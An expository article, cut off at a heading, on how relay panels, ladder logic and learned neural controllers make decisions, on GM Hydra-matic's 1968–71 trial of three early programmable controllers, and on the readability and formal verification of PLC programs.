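# From relay panels to programmable controllers: what the change suggests about replacing or wrapping learned controllers with readable logic

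## How relay panels, ladder programs and learned controllers make decisions

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads inputs, runs a stored program and sets outputs to control equipment such as pumps, valves and conveyor belts. Before PLCs, most factories used relay panels, which were cabinets of electromechanical switches whose wiring fixed which action followed from which conditions. Factories began switching to PLCs around 1970, with General Motors among the first. Ladder logic, the programming language that caught on for PLCs, looked like the wiring diagrams that electricians could already read.

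Some industrial equipment now runs on learned controllers, which get their behaviour from training on data or in simulation instead of from rules someone wrote. That behaviour is stored in numerical weights, usually those of a neural network. The people responsible for the equipment may well want the kind of logic the electricians of 1970 kept, which a trained person can follow from input to output and change with a predictable effect. Readable logic might replace the learned controller, or surround it and limit what it can do. Whether either is practical depends on how relay panels, ladder programs and networks get from input to output, and one small motor circuit is enough to compare them.

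### One motor, wired with relays

A relay consists of a coil and one or more contacts. Current through the coil creates a magnetic pull that moves the contacts. A normally open contact conducts only while the coil has current, and a normally closed contact conducts only while the coil has none. "Normal" here means at rest. *PLC Contact and Coil Programming* (Kuphaldt, 2025), a teaching module for technicians, lists the word among the ideas that students most easily misunderstand, because they take it to mean "usual". Engineers call a relay that switches the heavy current of a motor a contactor.

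The circuit has two buttons, Start and Stop, which both spring back when released. The motor must keep running after the operator releases Start, so the circuit needs a memory. All About Circuits' *Motor Control Circuits* describes the arrangement that industry commonly uses. Current reaches the contactor's coil through the normally closed Stop button and then the normally open Start button. A small extra contact on the contactor, called a seal-in contact, is wired in parallel with Start. When the operator presses Start, the coil is energized and the seal-in contact closes, which gives the current a second path around the button and keeps the coil energized after the operator lets go. Pressing Stop breaks the path that both branches share, so the coil loses power and the seal-in contact opens. The motor then stays off when the operator releases Stop.

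Contacts in series act as AND, contacts in parallel act as OR, and a normally closed contact acts as NOT. The wiring therefore computes:

```
Motor = (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop
```

The "Motor" on the right is the motor's state a moment earlier. To change the rule, someone has to move wires.

### The same rule as a program

In ladder logic the rule takes up one rung:

```
|       Start          Stop             Motor  |
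|---+----[ ]----+------[/]---------------( )---|
|   |           |                              |
|   |   Motor   |                              |
|   +----[ ]----+                              |
```

The outer verticals stand for the two sides of a power supply. Square brackets mark contacts, a slash marks a normally closed one, and the round brackets mark a coil. None of these is a physical part. Each contact is an instruction to read one bit of the PLC's memory, and the coil is an instruction to write one. The IEC (2025), the international body for electrical standards, defines ladder diagrams in its standard IEC 61131-3 alongside a textual language, Structured Text, in which the whole rung is a single line:

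```
Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop;
```

A PLC runs this line over and over. In each pass, or scan, it copies the state of every input into memory, runs the program from top to bottom, and then sets the outputs. A scan takes milliseconds. The table shows the motor during one start and one stop.

| Moment | Start | Stop | Motor before the scan | Motor after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
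| At rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator presses Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Operator lets go of Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator presses Stop | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator lets go of Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With neither button pressed, the motor may be running or stopped, depending on what happened earlier. Kuphaldt points out that this makes even such a short program harder to analyse than one without memory.

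### Finding the open contact

Relay diagrams came on paper, but a ladder diagram can also show the program's state while it runs. When a technician connects a laptop to the PLC, the editing software colours every contact that is closed at that instant. In Rockwell Automation's software, active rungs glow, according to *Monitor ladder logic*, while ABB's software draws true connections as thick blue lines and false ones as thick black lines.

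Suppose the motor will not start. A colleague holds down the Start button while the technician watches the rung. The Start contact lights up, so the button, its cable and its input channel all work. The coil stays dark, and so does the Stop contact between them. Because the Stop contact is normally closed, it goes dark when its bit is 1, which means voltage is arriving from the Stop circuit although nobody is touching the button. The technician therefore checks only the Stop button with a meter. If the whole rung had been lit and the motor still had not started, the fault would have been further along, in the output channel, the contactor or the motor itself.

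The method is more useful on longer programs. In one of Kuphaldt's exercises, a large pump has conditions for vibration, bearing temperature, oil pressure, motor temperature and the position of a valve. Any of them can keep the pump off, and the live display shows which one is doing so. ABB warns in its manual that the software calculates the display's colours from monitored variables, and Kuphaldt adds that they can be wrong when a bit changes too fast for the link, or several times within one scan.

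A readable rung can still be wrong. The rung above assumes a Stop button that sends voltage when someone presses it. If a wire falls off that button, the PLC receives no signal and the operator can no longer stop the motor. The usual fix is to use a normally closed button, which sends voltage until someone presses it or a wire breaks, and to change the contact in the program to match. Kuphaldt also describes a subtler fault. If the motor's overload protection has tripped when the operator presses Start, the motor doesn't move, but the program still latches its output on, and the motor starts when somebody resets the overload. Taking the seal-in signal from the contactor itself prevents this, because the program then latches only if the contactor has closed. The rung's four symbols don't show either fault, so finding them requires knowing how the devices wired to the PLC behave.

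### A controller that nobody wrote

A learned controller gets its policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, from training. In supervised learning, the training data contain the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts by trial and error, often in a simulator, and a numerical reward scores the results. Both methods adjust numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. The section *Feedforward Neural Networks* in Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook describes the basic step for supervised learning. The training algorithm calculates how fast the error changes with each weight, subtracts a small multiple of that rate from the weight, and repeats the process for the next batch of examples.

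A network for the motor can be small enough to work through by hand. Let the input r be 1 when someone is pressing Start or the motor is already running, and let s be 1 when someone is pressing Stop. There are two hidden units and one output, and the weights are invented for illustration:

```
h1     = relu(1.4*r + 0.9*s - 0.3)
h2     = relu(0.8*r + 1.7*s - 0.6)
total  = 8*h1 - 9*h2 - 4
output = sigmoid(total)
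```

The function relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The function sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The motor runs if the output is above 0.5, which happens exactly when the total is positive. With the motor running and nobody at the Stop button, h1 is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 and h2 is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The total is 8.8 − 1.8 − 4 = 3.0, the output is 0.95, and the motor keeps running. There are only four possible inputs:

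| r | s | h1 | h2 | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | −9.1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | −5.1 | 0.006 |

The network makes the same decision as the rung in every case, and its arithmetic can be checked by hand, but no single weight corresponds to the stop button. The input s enters through two positive weights, 0.9 and 1.7, so pressing Stop raises both hidden units. The rise in h1 pushes the motor towards running by 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, while the rise in h2 pushes it towards stopping by 9 × 1.7 = 15.3. The motor stops because the difference, 8.1, is larger than the 3.0 that was keeping it on. A technician could display all of these values live, but none of them would show the cause the way an open contact does on the rung. It is easy to guess that s stopped the motor when there are only two inputs,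 but usually not when there are two hundred, each feeding every hidden unit.

This obscurity comes more from training than from the network format. A person building the network by hand would need only one hidden unit, relu(r − s), which is 1 only when there is a request to run and no request to stop. *Feedforward Neural Networks* makes the same comparison for the rule "if x then y else z". The hand-made version has one hidden unit for "x and y" and another for "not x, and z". The trained version, after 10,000 passes through the data, is correct to within 1% and contains weights such as 2.47, 0.0000236 and −2.74. According to the textbook, it is difficult to explain why these weights work, another training run can produce quite different ones, and weights that are easy to explain "do not arise in practice". That network has 11 adjustable numbers, while another in the same section, which recognises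 handwritten digits, has 407,050, with 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs.

### Four meanings of "inspectable"

"Inspectable" covers several different abilities, and a controller can offer some of them without the others. It is therefore too simple to call ladder logic inspectable and networks not.

**Following one decision** means retracing how particular inputs led to a particular output. We can do this for the rung and, strictly speaking, for the network too, as the table above shows. Unlike the network's intermediate steps, each of the rung's stands for something in the plant.

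**Grasping the whole program** means knowing what it will do in all situations. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which is about predictive models rather than controllers, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can step through its entire calculation in reasonable time. He observes that the number of nodes in a decision tree can grow much faster than the length of the path each decision takes through it. A person may therefore follow each decision easily without grasping the whole tree. For this reason, Lipton denies that rule-based systems are inherently interpretable and suggests that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that people cannot grasp a very large number of simple rules. This applies equally to ladder logic, because real programs can run to thousands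 of rungs.

**Changing one rule with a predictable effect** matters more to a plant than to most users of prediction software, because plants change. If an engineer adds a guard-door contact in series on the motor's rung, the new contact can only keep the motor off. Now suppose the engineer wants the network's output for a normal run to be higher than 0.95, and raises the output weight of 8 to 11. The output rises to 0.998, as intended. But when someone presses Stop on a running motor, the total is now 22 − 17.1 − 4 = 0.9, and the motor keeps running. Edits to ladder programs can also have unexpected results. If two rungs write to the same coil, the later one sets its final state, so an edit to the earlier one may have no effect.

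**Proving a property** means showing that something holds for every input in a stated range. For the rung, the property "if Stop is 1, the motor is off" is easy to prove, since anything AND 0 is 0. The original network also has this property. When s is 1 and r is anywhere from 0 to 1, both hidden units are positive, so relu changes nothing and the total simplifies to 4r − 9.1. That is at most −5.1, so the motor is always off. This is a small example of formal verification, and it works even though a reader can't interpret the network's weights.

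### Four ways to deal with a learned controller

The simplest is to wrap it, which means leaving the network in place and passing its output through separate readable logic:

```
MotorOut := NetworkOutput AND NOT Stop;
```

The operator can now stop the motor whatever the network's weights are, even the ones the engineer spoiled. Wrapping a controller this way is older than learned controllers. In Kuphaldt's motor circuit, the overload contact sits in series with the contactor's coil, outside the PLC, so it cuts the motor off even if the PLC's output sticks on. But a wrapper covers only the dangers that somebody thought to write down, and it doesn't improve the network's own decisions.

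Engineers can instead verify the network as it stands, using arguments like the one that ended in 4r − 9.1, which software carries out for larger networks. The network remains unreadable, even if its weights are written out in a PLC language, as a project on CERN's cooling towers did. That changes where the network runs but makes the 0.9 no easier to understand.

They can instead replace the network with a readable copy. For the motor this is easy, because a table lists everything the network does. Kuphaldt's method turns any such table into ladder logic by drawing one string of series contacts for each row in which the output is on, then connecting the strings in parallel. The output is on in only one row of the network's table, so an exact copy needs a single string, r AND NOT s. But each added on/off input doubles the number of rows, so twenty inputs give 1,048,576 rows, and a temperature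 or a pressure has no finite list of values. Copies of realistic controllers are therefore approximations, and how closely they match the originals has to be measured.

The last possibility is to keep learned weights out of the running machine altogether and have an AI system write the control code, which engineers review and test before they load it. Everything then depends on the review. An AI system asked for the motor rule might produce this:

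```
Motor := Start OR (Motor AND NOT Stop);
```

The line is valid, short and readable, and it starts and stops the motor correctly as long as people press one button at a time. But with the bracket moved, a Start button that is held down or jammed overrides Stop.

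## General Motors, 1968 to 1971: three programmable controllers and why the ladder version won

In the late 1960s, the Hydra-matic division of General Motors (GM) in Ypsilanti, Michigan, made more than two million automatic transmissions a year. Its machines stood in transfer lines, where each part moved from one station to the next. One line, which turned raw castings into finished transmission cases, was 420 feet long and had 58 work stations and 329 cutting tools. Relay panels ran the lines, usually with one cabinet per machine. *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)* (Ball, 2015) reports that the relays gave off heat, their contacts bounced, and short circuits knocked out other components. One estimate put the cost of downtime on a single line at $1,600 a minute in 1965 dollars. At that rate, a three-minute stoppage cost roughly as much as a new car, which sold for about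 $5,000.

Changing a working machine was also slow. Engineers had to revise all its documentation and then rewire the panel, which took hours, according to *Борьба за разработку ПЛК* (Control Engineering Россия, 2014). The article draws on Randy Brodzik's conversations with Dave Emmett, who led Hydra-matic's circuitry group. In April 1968 Emmett proposed replacing the panels with a "standard machine controller". Bill Stone, who supervised machine and gear development, presented the idea at a machine-tool forum in May, and the division sent suppliers a four-page specification in June.

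### What GM asked for and what it received

The controller had to use solid-state components and withstand the high voltages and vibration of a factory. It needed 32 inputs, expandable to 256; 16 outputs, expandable to 128; and about a thousand words of memory, expandable to four thousand. It had to run eight timers at once and keep its program intact through a power failure of up to 12 hours. Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs*, also by Ball, adds that the controller had to show the state of its inputs and outputs.

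Accounts differ on whether GM asked for ladder logic. In Ball's version, the controller only had to be easy for the plant to program and reprogram. Automation Primer's *Birth of the Programmable Controller* lists programming "in line with already accepted relay ladder logic" among Stone's criteria. Ball's version fits the later events better, because two of the three prototypes did not use ladder diagrams, yet Hydra-matic's managers said that all three met the specification.

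Seven companies received the specification, and three delivered a controller. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was an established minicomputer maker, and GM's staff reportedly favoured it at the start. Information Instruments, known as 3-I, was a small firm that had long worked for Hydra-matic. Modicon was a new company that grew out of Bedford Associates, a Massachusetts engineering consultancy.

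| Controller | Maker | Delivered | Job at the plant | Program written as | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-14 | DEC | June 1969 | Gear grinder | Boolean equations | Until 1971 |
| PDQ-II | 3-I | Summer 1969 | Part of an assembly machine | Boolean equations | Until 1971 |
| 084 | Modicon | November 1969 | Gear grinder | Ladder diagrams | More than ten years |

Work on the 084 began before GM's specification existed. Dick Morley, who co-founded Bedford Associates, was tired of spending about six months programming and debugging a minicomputer for each new client, and on 1 January 1968 he wrote a memo describing a simpler controller. Ladder logic was added to the plan a few months later, according to *The father of invention* (Dunn, 2009). Ball traces the decision to demonstrations that spring, when machine builders saw the prototype and gave their reactions. So the notation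 came from talking to prospective customers. The machine underneath was still a computer, and the patent, *Digital Computer-Industrial Controller System and Apparatus* (Fletcher and Rosseau, 1972), covers a small general-purpose one with program modules that simulate relays, timers and counters.

### Adding a guard door to each machine

Adding a guard-door contact to the motor rung, as in the previous section, shows how much work a small change required. On the 084, an electrician plugged in a programming unit and keyed in the rung with the extra contact. On the two Boolean machines, an engineer wrote an equation such as:

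```
Motor = (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop AND GuardClosed
```

For the PDQ-II, the engineer then punched the program onto paper tape, using a teletypewriter connected to a minicomputer, and fed it in with a special loader. The PDP-14 also needed a punched tape, but its program had to be physically wired into memory. Walker (2012) explains in *The Programmable Logic Controller* that DEC's design stored each bit by the path of a wire through small magnetic cores. Nobody could change this memory electrically, so the customer sent the new program to DEC and got a newly woven memory board back about a week later.

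DEC chose woven memory because, as Walker describes the company's patent, it was cheaper than rewritable memory, and engineers could develop and test a program on a separate computer before it was woven. It also kept the controller from losing its program, which could have meant losing control of the machine. The woven wires protected the program from electrical noise, but the plant's staff couldn't correct it themselves.

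Not everyone agrees that a change had to go through DEC. Richard Lundy, who managed programs at 3-I, recalled the same exchange of programs and boards as Ball and thought it made the PDP-14 unviable, but he worked for a competitor. DEC called the memory "easily alterable in the field" in *The PDP-14 Programmable Controller* (1972). According to a discussion of the November 1969 manual on a mailing list about old computers (Vince, 2015), DEC's factory usually did the initial programming, but customers could also rewire the memory on site, and most of one chapter of the manual was an attempt to explain how.

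The sources also disagree about the notation. Ball says the PDP-14 was programmed in Boolean equations, while DEC's 1972 brochure lists English statements, Boolean equations and ladder diagrams as options. The dates explain this difference. Digital Equipment Corporation's *Control Relay Translator* (1972) describes ladder entry as a "new technique", alongside Boolean software that customers already knew. Digital Equipment Corporation's *PDP 14 Product Summary* (1972) also lists a rewritable memory, which a customer could reload as soon as a new program was ready. Hydra-matic had replaced its PDP-14 in 1971, so its engineers most likely worked with Boolean equations and a woven memory throughout.

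### What Stone's figures measured

Stone returned to the machine-tool forum in May 1970 with results. Relay controls had averaged 26 failures a month for every 100 machine inputs, and Stone projected that the new controller would reduce this to 8. Electrical repair had taken about 26 hours a month per 100 inputs with relays and took 13 with the controller.

These numbers are the best quantitative evidence from the trial, but they came almost entirely from the PDP-14, which by then had run for nearly a year. The 084 had been in the plant for about six months. Stone measured the benefit of replacing relays with a solid-state programmable controller. The figures are not evidence for ladder notation, because the PDP-14 didn't use it.

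The figures also aren't evidence that faults became easier to find. If both sets of figures cover the same equipment, repairs took about an hour per failure with relays (26 hours for 26 failures) and about 1.6 hours with the PDP-14 (13 hours for 8 failures). The whole reduction in repair time would then have come from fewer failures. The longer average doesn't prove that the PDP-14 was harder to repair, because solid-state parts may have eliminated quick repairs, such as swapping a worn relay, and left the awkward ones. The figure of 8 failures was also a projection. Still, a claim that readable logic shortened repairs would need other data.

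DEC did give technicians some help with faults. Every input and output had a lamp, and the *PDP 14 Product Summary* works through an example in which solenoid 25 should switch on when limit switches 10 and 16 are both on. If the solenoid's lamp stays dark, the technician checks the lamps of the two switches. A dark lamp there points to a faulty switch. If both are lit, the fault is in the controller, and a handheld tester narrows it down to a module. This method works well if the technician knows that solenoid 25 depends on switches 10 and 16, but the lamps show only which signals are on, so the technician needs a listing or a drawing to find that rule.

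### Did ladder logic decide the contest?

Ball puts ladder logic "first and foremost" among the reasons the plant's engineers and electricians came to prefer the 084. Boolean equations suited computer engineers, but the average electrician already understood ladder diagrams. Emmett similarly argued at the time that a language close to the existing relay diagrams would give the smoothest transition and the lowest training and support costs. Emmett also thought that a new technology would spread widely only if it modelled existing practice.

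Yet the three controllers differed in more than notation. The week's wait for a new memory board could have ruled out the PDP-14 whatever language it used. In GM's own comparison of the three machines, quoted in Control Engineering Россия, the PDP-14 failed the memory requirement because its memory was read-only. Hydra-matic's managers, however, said that all three met the specification. Perhaps they meant that each controller did its job on the factory floor, while the comparison covered the requirements line by line. GM also marked DEC down as the only supplier unwilling to provide a program listing for the table of connections, because such a listing speeds up installation and fault-finding and reduces errors. That supports readable documentation, but not ladder diagrams in particular, because 3-I provided a listing too.

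Comparing the 084 with the PDQ-II is therefore more informative. The plant could reload both on site, and GM preferred both to the PDP-14 in its comparison. The PDQ-II also had a reputation for speed among Hydra-matic's computer engineers. The two differed obviously in notation, and the PDQ-II was gone by 1971. But changing the PDQ-II's program also required a teletypewriter, a minicomputer interface and a special loader, while the 084 needed only its plug-in unit. Automation Primer adds that the PDQ-II was large. Trying a PDQ-II with ladder diagrams, or an 084 with Boolean equations, would have separated the effect of notation from the effects of these other differences, but nobody at the plant tried either.

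Modicon's telephone service is a weaker explanation. Customers could call for help with programming and fault-finding, which Walker notes was new for such small controllers. Modicon's patent also describes how a plant could send its program by telephone to a central station for diagnosis, or get a fresh copy if the controller lost its memory. The service must have reassured electricians who had never owned a computer. But the PDP-14's woven memory didn't lose its program in the first place, and Ball mentions the service without giving it as a reason for the choice.

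The evidence on price is thin. According to Control Engineering, the early PLCs cost between $3,500 and $7,000, when a typical minicomputer installation cost about $200,000. All three were therefore far cheaper than a minicomputer, but the range doesn't show how their prices compared with one another. Packt's *A brief history of Rockwell Automation* calls the PDQ-II expensive but gives no figure. At $1,600 a minute, though, two to five minutes of downtime on the transfer line cost as much as a controller. A plant losing money at that rate had little reason to choose a controller it found harder to maintain just to save a few thousand dollars.

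Morley gave half the credit to the hardware. In Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Christening the controller*, he recalled that an engineer at Landis, a machine builder, wrapped welding cables around a running 084 and poured a Coke over it in front of DEC's president, and the controller kept working. Emmett's side also held that only the 084 had a properly protected case, but DEC's 1972 brochure describes the PDP-14 as mounted in a standard industrial enclosure that needed no cooling. Morley also said that DEC soon cancelled the PDP-14, but DEC was still advertising it in 1972. The 084 may well have been the tougher machine, but all three prototypes were still running in the plant going into 1970.

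Rival groups inside Hydra-matic also backed different controllers. Emmett's circuitry group campaigned for the 084, and the computer group for the PDQ-II, which allowed more complex logic. Douglas Brant, who worked on the specification, remembered a struggle over territory. Each group had an interest in its own preference, because the notation would affect which group could maintain the machines. Which notation was easier to read depended on the reader. Walker describes DEC's Boolean statements as functionally equivalent to ladder notation but "from a different notational tradition", and the equation for the guarded motor is neither longer nor more obscure than its rung. The computer group probably found the equation clearer, but it was the electricians who had to get a stopped line moving again.

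Some of the best evidence for ladder logic is that other manufacturers soon copied it, although their hardware and prices differed from Modicon's. Even DEC added it to the PDP-14 in 1972, so *Control Engineering* is wrong to say that DEC never improved the controller's complicated programming before leaving the business. Ladder notation alone didn't save the PDP-14, however. It came too late for Hydra-matic, and an engineer still needed one of DEC's PDP-8 family of computers to enter the diagrams.

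Ladder logic was probably the main reason the 084 outlasted the PDQ-II, and one of several reasons it outlasted the PDP-14. This judgement rests mostly on the recollections of people who had taken sides and on two histories by the same writer. Brant later said that Modicon's format was so close to the relay diagrams already in use that its victory was quite logical.

### The drawings came first

Before the 084, engineers used ladder diagrams to specify relay panels, and a panel was one way to implement a diagram. In its 1972 brochure on ladder entry, Digital Equipment Corporation explained how to convert such a diagram into a program. The engineer starts with the finished diagram, which already contains all of the logic, then numbers each input and output terminal and each point where lines branch, and types in the contacts one after another.

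In a 1968 paper, Stone complained about the documentation of the plant's machines as well as their reliability, so some panels probably no longer matched their diagrams. An electrician could resolve a mismatch by tracing the wires. This was tedious, but it worked because every wire and contact had a definite place in the logic.

A correct drawing also did not guarantee a correct controller. The relays in a panel respond to their inputs at the same time, each taking around 10 to 20 milliseconds to switch, whereas a PLC works through its instructions one by one. The PDP-14 took about 15 milliseconds per thousand words of program, or about 60 milliseconds with a full memory. According to Automation Primer, Morley recalled that the original 084 had only 125 words of memory and was much too slow to match relays, and the engineers had to expand the memory to a thousand words and then to four thousand.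 They had to get the timing right, but they did not have to discover what each output should depend on, and they could check the new program against the old drawing.

A network trained to run a cooling plant comes with no such drawing. Its training reward might be "use less electricity", which doesn't specify the conditions for starting a particular pump. To give electricians a ladder program for that plant, someone would first have to work out those conditions from the network's behaviour, then find a way to check them without an old drawing. Nobody at Hydra-matic faced that task. Even the two controllers the plant removed in 1971 ran equations that engineers had written and could read.

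## How readable ladder programs remain: large plants, hidden code and Stuxnet

A program for the 084 had to fit into a few thousand words of memory. By 2001, engineers in the car industry were writing ladder programs with tens of thousands of rungs. Lucas and Tilbury's *The Practice of Industrial Logic Design* describes how these engineers worked. From September to December of that year, Lucas watched logic designers at Lamb Technicon, which built machining lines, for about 110 hours on 28 days, noting what they were doing in intervals of ten or twenty minutes.

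The designers generally estimated that the logic for automatic production made up about 10% of a program. The rest ran the manual modes, enforced interlocks, and maintained the data for operator screens and diagnostic messages. A learned controller trained to run a process well would mainly take over the automatic part, so somebody would still have to write most of the other 90%.

Team leaders spent only 6% of their project time writing new logic. They spent 44% coordinating and planning, 22% copying and adapting existing rungs, 15% on the memory map (a list of every input, output and internal bit), and 10% debugging. These figures cover only about 35 hours of the leaders' time, and most debugging comes later in a project. Lucas and Tilbury estimated that a leader responsible for 3,000 rungs would need about five months, even with so much copying.

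The designers kept their programs traceable by convention, giving each output a single rung and generally avoiding latched coils, which hold a bit on until another rung clears it. Academic researchers had proposed generating ladder programs with one rung for each step of a sequence and latches to remember the current step. Lucas and Tilbury object that this would defeat industry's main debugging methods. Both styles are valid ladder logic, so the notation alone doesn't make a program easy to trace.

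### Tracing an output and following a part

How much a reader can learn from a ladder program depends on the question. Lucas and Tilbury (2005), in *Methods of measuring the size and complexity of PLC programs*, examined the manufacturer's 27-rung program for a small test line with a drill, two milling stations and three conveyors. They posed four questions about the line and graded each as easy, moderate or hard to answer from the program.

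The reader could easily find out why the drill's conveyor had not started by checking the contacts on the one rung that controls it. Finding out what happens to a part after drilling was hard, because the reader has to notice a latch called Drill Done, work out when it turns on and off, and then reason through five more rungs. Predicting what would happen if somebody put an extra part on a conveyor was also hard, since that means simulating the program and the machine together over many cycles. Returning the line to idle after someone had removed a part was easy, but only because the programmer had foreseen the need and included a prominent reset latch.

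Tracing an output back to its possible causes meant checking about four rungs on average, while finding everything a rung might affect meant searching all 27. Many editors shorten the forward search with a cross-reference table, which lists the rungs that use a given bit. The difference still matters because a technician repairing a fault usually works backwards, while an engineer planning a change has to work forwards. Ladder logic is therefore better suited to repairs than to changes with wide effects.

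Petri nets, diagrams that show a process as a sequence of states, made it easier to follow a part through the process but harder to explain why an output had not turned on, compared with ladder programs. The comparison is rough because the researchers graded by their own judgement and different people had written the programs.

*Language impact on productivity for industrial end users* (Fronchetti, Ritschel and colleagues, 2022) tested directly how well people understand ladder logic. In the study, 175 technical employees of a multinational engineering company watched a video of just over four minutes and then did ten multiple-choice exercises on one or two rungs each. The average score was 8.5, and 52 people (30%) got all ten right. The researchers count a single mistake as a failure, arguing that nobody could program a realistic system at one error per ten small programs. That is a harsh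 standard for a survey. Only 66 of the participants had used ladder logic before, and the exercises gave them no live display to check their reading against.

Participants scored 87% on exercises with one rung and 82% on those with two, which the researchers call a negligible difference. Normally closed contacts caused more trouble, with participants scoring 81% on exercises that contained them and 93% on the others. The most common complaint in the comments, made by 27 people, was that ladder logic is poorly suited to large or complex projects. Some said they lost track when one rung's output served as another's input.

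Fronchetti and colleagues also point out that fewer engineers now know relay diagrams. A new employee without the training that Hydra-matic's electricians had must learn the symbols from scratch. Ladder logic is nevertheless still the usual choice, especially in North America, partly because it is easy to maintain, according to Control Design's *Ladder diagram remains first choice for PLC programming* (2025).

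### How clear rungs add up to an unclear program

A rung shows which bits it reads, but not which other rungs write those bits, or when. The order of the rungs matters too, because the PLC works through them from top to bottom in each scan. Two rungs for counting parts on a conveyor are enough to show the effect:

```
|     Sensor      SensorBefore         NewPart      |
|------[ ]------------[/]----------------( )--------|
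|                                                   |
|     Sensor                         SensorBefore   |
|------[ ]-------------------------------( )--------|
```

A part blocks the sensor for many scans, but the counter should go up only once. NewPart should be on for a single scan, when the sensor is on and was off in the previous scan. The second rung stores the sensor's state for the next scan.

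| Scan | Sensor | NewPart, rungs as drawn | NewPart, rungs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, part arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, part still there | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, part has left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the rungs as drawn, SensorBefore is still 0 when the PLC reaches the first rung in scan 2, so NewPart turns on. If the rungs are swapped, the PLC sets SensorBefore to 1 before it reaches the NewPart rung, so NewPart never turns on and the counter stays at zero.

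Both versions have the same contacts and coils. The swap would not change the drawing of a relay panel, because the same wires would still connect the same parts. The live display is little help, because NewPart is on for only a few milliseconds in the working version, usually too briefly for the laptop to show. While a part sits at the sensor, a technician would see the Sensor contact lit and everything after it dark in both versions.

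Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins (2026), in *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation*, express this mathematically. Each rung is a function that turns one state into another, and a routine is the composition of its rungs:

```
routine = u_k ∘ ... ∘ u_2 ∘ u_1
```

The order in which u₁ and u₂ are applied generally changes the result. Rockwell's and Siemens's controllers also reportedly differ substantially in how they execute programs, although both nominally follow IEC 61131-3. A reader may therefore need to know the controller's make as well as the diagram.

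Latches and timers add more of the memory that already complicated the motor's single rung. A latched bit may be on because of something that happened an hour ago, and a timer's output depends on how long its input has been on, so a reader can't explain either by looking only at the current state of the contacts.

Many older ladder programs use such memory to step a machine through a sequence. In *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model*, Zhang and de Sousa (2025) argue that maintainers could understand these programs better as Sequential Function Charts, an IEC standard language that draws the steps in order. Converting a chart to ladder logic is trivial, but the reverse is a long-standing problem, partly because the number of possible states grows too quickly for existing algorithms. Zhang and de Sousa trained a small 2024 language model on 100 examples, and it correctly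 converted 79% of the programs in a test set that included every type of branch. The test programs were artificial and had no inputs or outputs, so the result is weak evidence about real plants. The difficulty of the conversion still matters for readability, because a ladder program contains the whole sequence but a reader has to reconstruct it.

### Checking ladder programs by computation

Software can do some of the simulation that would take a person too long. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a tool that reads ladder diagrams in a standard exchange format. It follows every path from the left-hand rail to each coil and turns the contacts along the way into a logical condition. It then tries to prove that stated properties hold in every scan, for any inputs.

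One of their examples, from a PLC maker's published code, controls a pump that fills a tank from a pool. With shortened names, its five rungs amount to this, where each level sensor is on when water reaches it:

```
IF (Auto AND PoolLow AND NOT TankLow AND NOT TankHigh)
   OR (Start AND PoolLow AND NOT TankHigh)
THEN Pump := 1; END_IF;

IF NOT PoolLow OR Stop OR TankHigh
THEN Pump := 0; END_IF;
```

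The engineers want to guarantee that the pump never runs when the pool is empty, when the tank is full, or while someone is pressing Stop. The last guarantee depends on the order of the two statements. If they were swapped, someone holding Start could keep the pump running while a colleague pressed Stop. The other two guarantees would still hold, because both ways of starting the pump require water in the pool and room in the tank.

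The proof uses induction over scans. The tool shows that the properties hold in the first k scans, and that whenever they have held for k scans in a row, they also hold in the next one. For the pump, k = 2 was enough. The proof covers all 64 combinations of the six inputs in every scan, and it took 50 milliseconds. Proofs for two other programs, of four and six rungs, took 60 and 40 milliseconds. These programs are tiny, so the results don't show how the tool would perform on 20,000 rungs. The tool also doesn't model timers. The researchers left out a traffic-light program because the tool had reduced one of the program's timed outputs to a constant.

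An earlier version of the tool had also passed all three programs. However, it could not interpret the graphical connections, so it dropped the rungs without warning and checked a program in which the pump never ran. The property was true because a pump that never runs cannot run dry, but the proof gave no assurance about the real program. Dantas and colleagues had documented the flaw and built the new version to fix it.

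Engineers have also checked a full-sized safety system, the PLC program that keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam at GSI, a particle accelerator centre in Germany. The program has too many possible configurations to test them all. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how GSI's engineers wrote the requirements as tables and diagrams, one team at the research centre CERN wrote the program, and another CERN team compared the two using PLCverif, CERN's own checking tool. When they found discrepancies, the teams corrected the program or the requirements and repeated the comparison until none remained.

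Even the checkers could not read part of the code, because Siemens hides the contents of some ready-made functions. They ran these functions in simulation, recorded how the outputs responded to the inputs, and wrote replacements, about 100 lines long in one case. They then proved that each replacement matched every recorded scenario. A replacement could still differ from Siemens's code in a scenario they had not simulated.

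At CERN, PLCverif has found safety violations that manual review had missed, according to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026). PLCverif accepts Siemens's textual languages but not standard ladder files, so these successes are evidence for checking PLC programs by computation, not for ladder diagrams in particular. Such checking also doesn't require readable code, as the motor network showed.

### When the screen and the controller disagree

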